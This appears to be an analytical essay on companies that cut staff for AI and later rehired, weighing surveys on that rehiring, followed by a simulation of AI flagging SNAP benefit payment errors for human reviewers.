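IBM's AI agent AskHR answers employees' questions about matters such as pay, leave and transfers. Fortune (July 2024) reported that AskHR handled 94% of these questions and about 10.1 million interactions a year. Employees were dissatisfied with the HR service at first. After IBM asked them what they wanted and made the answers shorter and more direct, the satisfaction score rose into the 80s.

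If the 94% applies to all 10.1 million interactions, people still have to deal with the other 6%, or about 600,000 a year. At 20 minutes each, that would take 200,000 hours, or the time of more than 100 full-time staff. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) cites the same 94% two years later, so either the tool has stopped improving on this measure or IBM is still quoting an old figure. The figure measures how many questions didn't need a person, not how many AskHR answered correctly.

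Replacement seems to have lasted at IBM too. In May 2025 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred HR staff. He added that total employment had risen because IBM had hired more programmers and salespeople. Those hires did not restore the HR jobs, although Information Age describes IBM as having rehired staff after automating much of its HR department.

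IBM confirms that Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, announced in February 2026 that the company would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year. According to Fortune (2026), she also said that AI can now do many of the old entry-level duties, so IBM had rewritten the jobs. Junior programmers will spend less time on routine code and more with customers, and HR staff will step in when a chatbot falls short. IBM didn't say how many people it had been hiring, so the tripled intake may still be small. People often cite the plan as a sign that AI disappointed IBM, but AskHR could still be working very well, since a company can automate one task and hire people for others.

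### The common cases and the rest

Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and IBM have all ended up using a tool for the most common requests and people for the rest. Illingworth argues that companies underestimate what those people contribute because they count what the automation produces and overlook the trouble that staff used to prevent. This is plausible, since a company can count answered questions but has no record of the disputes its staff prevented.

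Uncommon cases can hold much of the value without being very different from the rest. Suppose they make up 6% of the work, and a mistake in one costs 20 times as much as a mistake in a routine case. If mistakes are equally likely in both, the uncommon cases account for about 56% of the expected loss. The 20 is invented, and no company here has published the real figure, so it is still a guess, though a reasonable one, that much of the value for these employers lay in the remaining cases.

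The pattern also fits some cases better than others. Klarna's customers complained about complicated questions, as the pattern predicts. At Commonwealth Bank, call volume is enough to explain the reversal. Illingworth writes that the companies did not find the technology incapable of the work, but according to GoAuto, Ford executives said automated systems had failed to match the judgment of experienced inspectors. Ford's problem was missing knowledge, which can cause mistakes in common cases as easily as in rare ones.

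Meta's experience shows that the results are hard to judge even with good internal data. Huxiu recounts media reports that Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60% with the help of AI. It laid off about 10% of its staff in May 2026, then cancelled a second round planned for November. Over a year, code changes that employees made with AI rose by 220%, but new features and upgrades for users rose by 36%. Serious technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and the time employees spent on emergencies by 70%.

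How bad these figures look for AI depends on the unit of measurement. Incidents per new feature rose by only about 3%, because the number of features grew almost as fast as incidents did. Incidents per AI-assisted code change fell by more than half. However, time spent on emergencies grew faster than the number of incidents, so each incident took about 21% more time. The layoffs may have contributed to that increase by removing people who knew how to fix things.

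### Surveys of regret and rehiring

Individual cases can't show how common such reversals are. Huxiu reports two surveys that tried to find out.

Careerminds, which sells career services for people who lose their jobs, surveyed 600 HR professionals who had been through layoffs at work in the past year. More than three-quarters said their company had cut jobs because of AI or other new technology. Only 8.4% said the AI-driven restructuring had fully met expectations and that they would do it the same way again, while 54.6% said the cuts had not been worthwhile, because AI needed more human oversight than expected.

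Among companies that had cut jobs for AI, 35.6% had refilled more than half of the positions, and another 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half. These results suggest that regret was widespread, but also that most of the companies had left at least half of the jobs unfilled.

Robert Half, a staffing company, surveyed more than 2,000 American hiring managers in 2026. Huxiu reports that 32% of the companies that had cut jobs because of AI later brought back the same or a similar job. Illingworth reports the 32% as a share of all hiring managers, which would make rehiring much more common. For example, if a quarter of the managers had cut jobs because of AI, 32% of that group would be 8% of all managers.

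An older survey, which Illingworth also cites, shows why the difference matters. In April 2025 Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, reported that 39% of business leaders had laid people off because of AI. Of those leaders, 55% admitted to wrong decisions, but they made up only about 21% of all leaders surveyed.

Robert Half also asked why companies had changed course. The most common reasons were that AI lacked employees' knowledge of the business (40%), that the work needed human relationships (39%), and that companies had underestimated how much checking AI would need (38%). These add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently give more than one reason. Only the third reason is directly about catching AI's errors, although a lack of business knowledge can also cause errors.

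Both sponsors have a commercial interest in the results. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it benefits from a finding that they cut too many staff. Careerminds works for companies that lay people off, and benefits if they worry about doing it badly. The numbers may still be accurate, but Huxiu gives only the results, not the survey questions, and small changes in wording could change the answers. A manager who agrees that AI "needed more oversight than expected" may still prefer it to the staff it replaced.

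Companies can also rehire staff for reasons other than the quality of their AI. Syndio, which makes software for setting pay, laid people off in May 2026 to become leaner for the AI era. Several employees it wanted to keep then resigned, so in August it rehired a labour economist it had laid off.

In other companies, AI never took over the work. The research firm Forrester calls it "AI washing" when companies lay people off for financial reasons but attribute the layoffs to AI they don't yet have working. In late 2025, it predicted that companies would quietly reverse half of the layoffs attributed to AI, with some of the jobs returning abroad or at lower pay. Rehiring for work that AI never did is not evidence of how often AI makes mistakes.

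The surveys also lack a comparison with ordinary layoffs. Companies have always cut too many jobs in bad years and refilled some later. If they usually refill a third of the jobs they cut, a similar rate after AI layoffs would be unremarkable. A better study would choose companies when they announce AI layoffs, follow all of them for two years, and compare them with similar companies that cut jobs for other reasons. It would also include the companies that never needed their old staff back, which news reports tend to miss because those companies have nothing to announce.

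### Food benefits in the United States

Most of these employers had no published figure for how often their staff made mistakes. SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, has one for every state. State auditors take a random sample of households each month, interview them again and work out what each should have received. The payment error rate is overpayments plus underpayments, as a share of all benefits. In fiscal 2024 the official national rate was 10.93%, with overpayments at 9.26% and underpayments at 1.67%. The rate measures dollars rather than cases, and includes errors caused by applicants leaving something out.

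A 2025 law gives states a strong reason to reduce it. From October 2027, a state whose rate is 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of its benefit costs, although a farm bill before the Senate would delay this. Such a state would owe at least $100 million a year if it distributed $2 billion in benefits.

The first premise of the case for automating is unusually well supported here, but the second requires an error rate for AI on the same applications, which states don't have. The evidence is therefore a poor reason to replace the officials, but a much better reason to try AI as a checker. The November 2026 simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* uses it this way. An official decides the case, and AI compares the decision with the documents. An experienced reviewer looks at anything the AI flags, and the official corrects real errors before the money goes out.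 A false flag then takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, whereas a wrong decision by an AI system working alone could leave a family short of food.

The simulation assumes that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and that 80% of flags are real errors. It also assumes that, without a flag, a reviewer needs 10 minutes to search one part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of finding and correcting the errors there. Of the 49 jurisdictions in the study, 27 start at or above the 6% threshold, and the table shows how many of those would fall below it.

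| Assumption | AI flags only | AI flags plus ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags 80% of detectable errors, and reviewers correct 80% of those | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags only 60% | 17 | 25 |
| Reviewers correct only 60% | 17 | 24 |
| AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |

When reviewers look only at flags, they correct 64% of the detectable errors in the main case (0.8 × 0.8) and 48% if either detection or correction is weaker. When they also do ordinary review, weaker correction leaves slightly more errors uncorrected than weaker detection does, because reviewers may still find an error the AI missed, but they don't search a flagged case further after dealing with the flag.

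Some errors, such as failing to report income from a job the applicant never mentioned, leave no trace in the documents. This is why reviewing AI flags quickly brings California below the threshold but can't bring Massachusetts below it, however much time reviewers spend.

Without AI, reviewers can still bring 25 of the 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, nearly as many as with it, if a statistical model picks out the riskiest cases. AI mainly saves time, since review without it takes about seven times as long in the typical jurisdiction. Part of that estimated saving depends on assuming that reviewers succeed more often with a flag than without one. If they succeed 80% of the time either way, review without AI takes only 2.8 times as long.

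The simulation assumes AI's detection rate, since no AI system read any case files. It also leaves out households that turned out to be ineligible, so most states start with a lower error rate than their official one and can reach the target more easily. It doesn't measure whether false flags would delay benefits or make applicants send in more documents. A state could measure the detection rate fairly cheaply by giving an AI system the original files of cases its auditors have already checked and counting how many of the known errors it finds.
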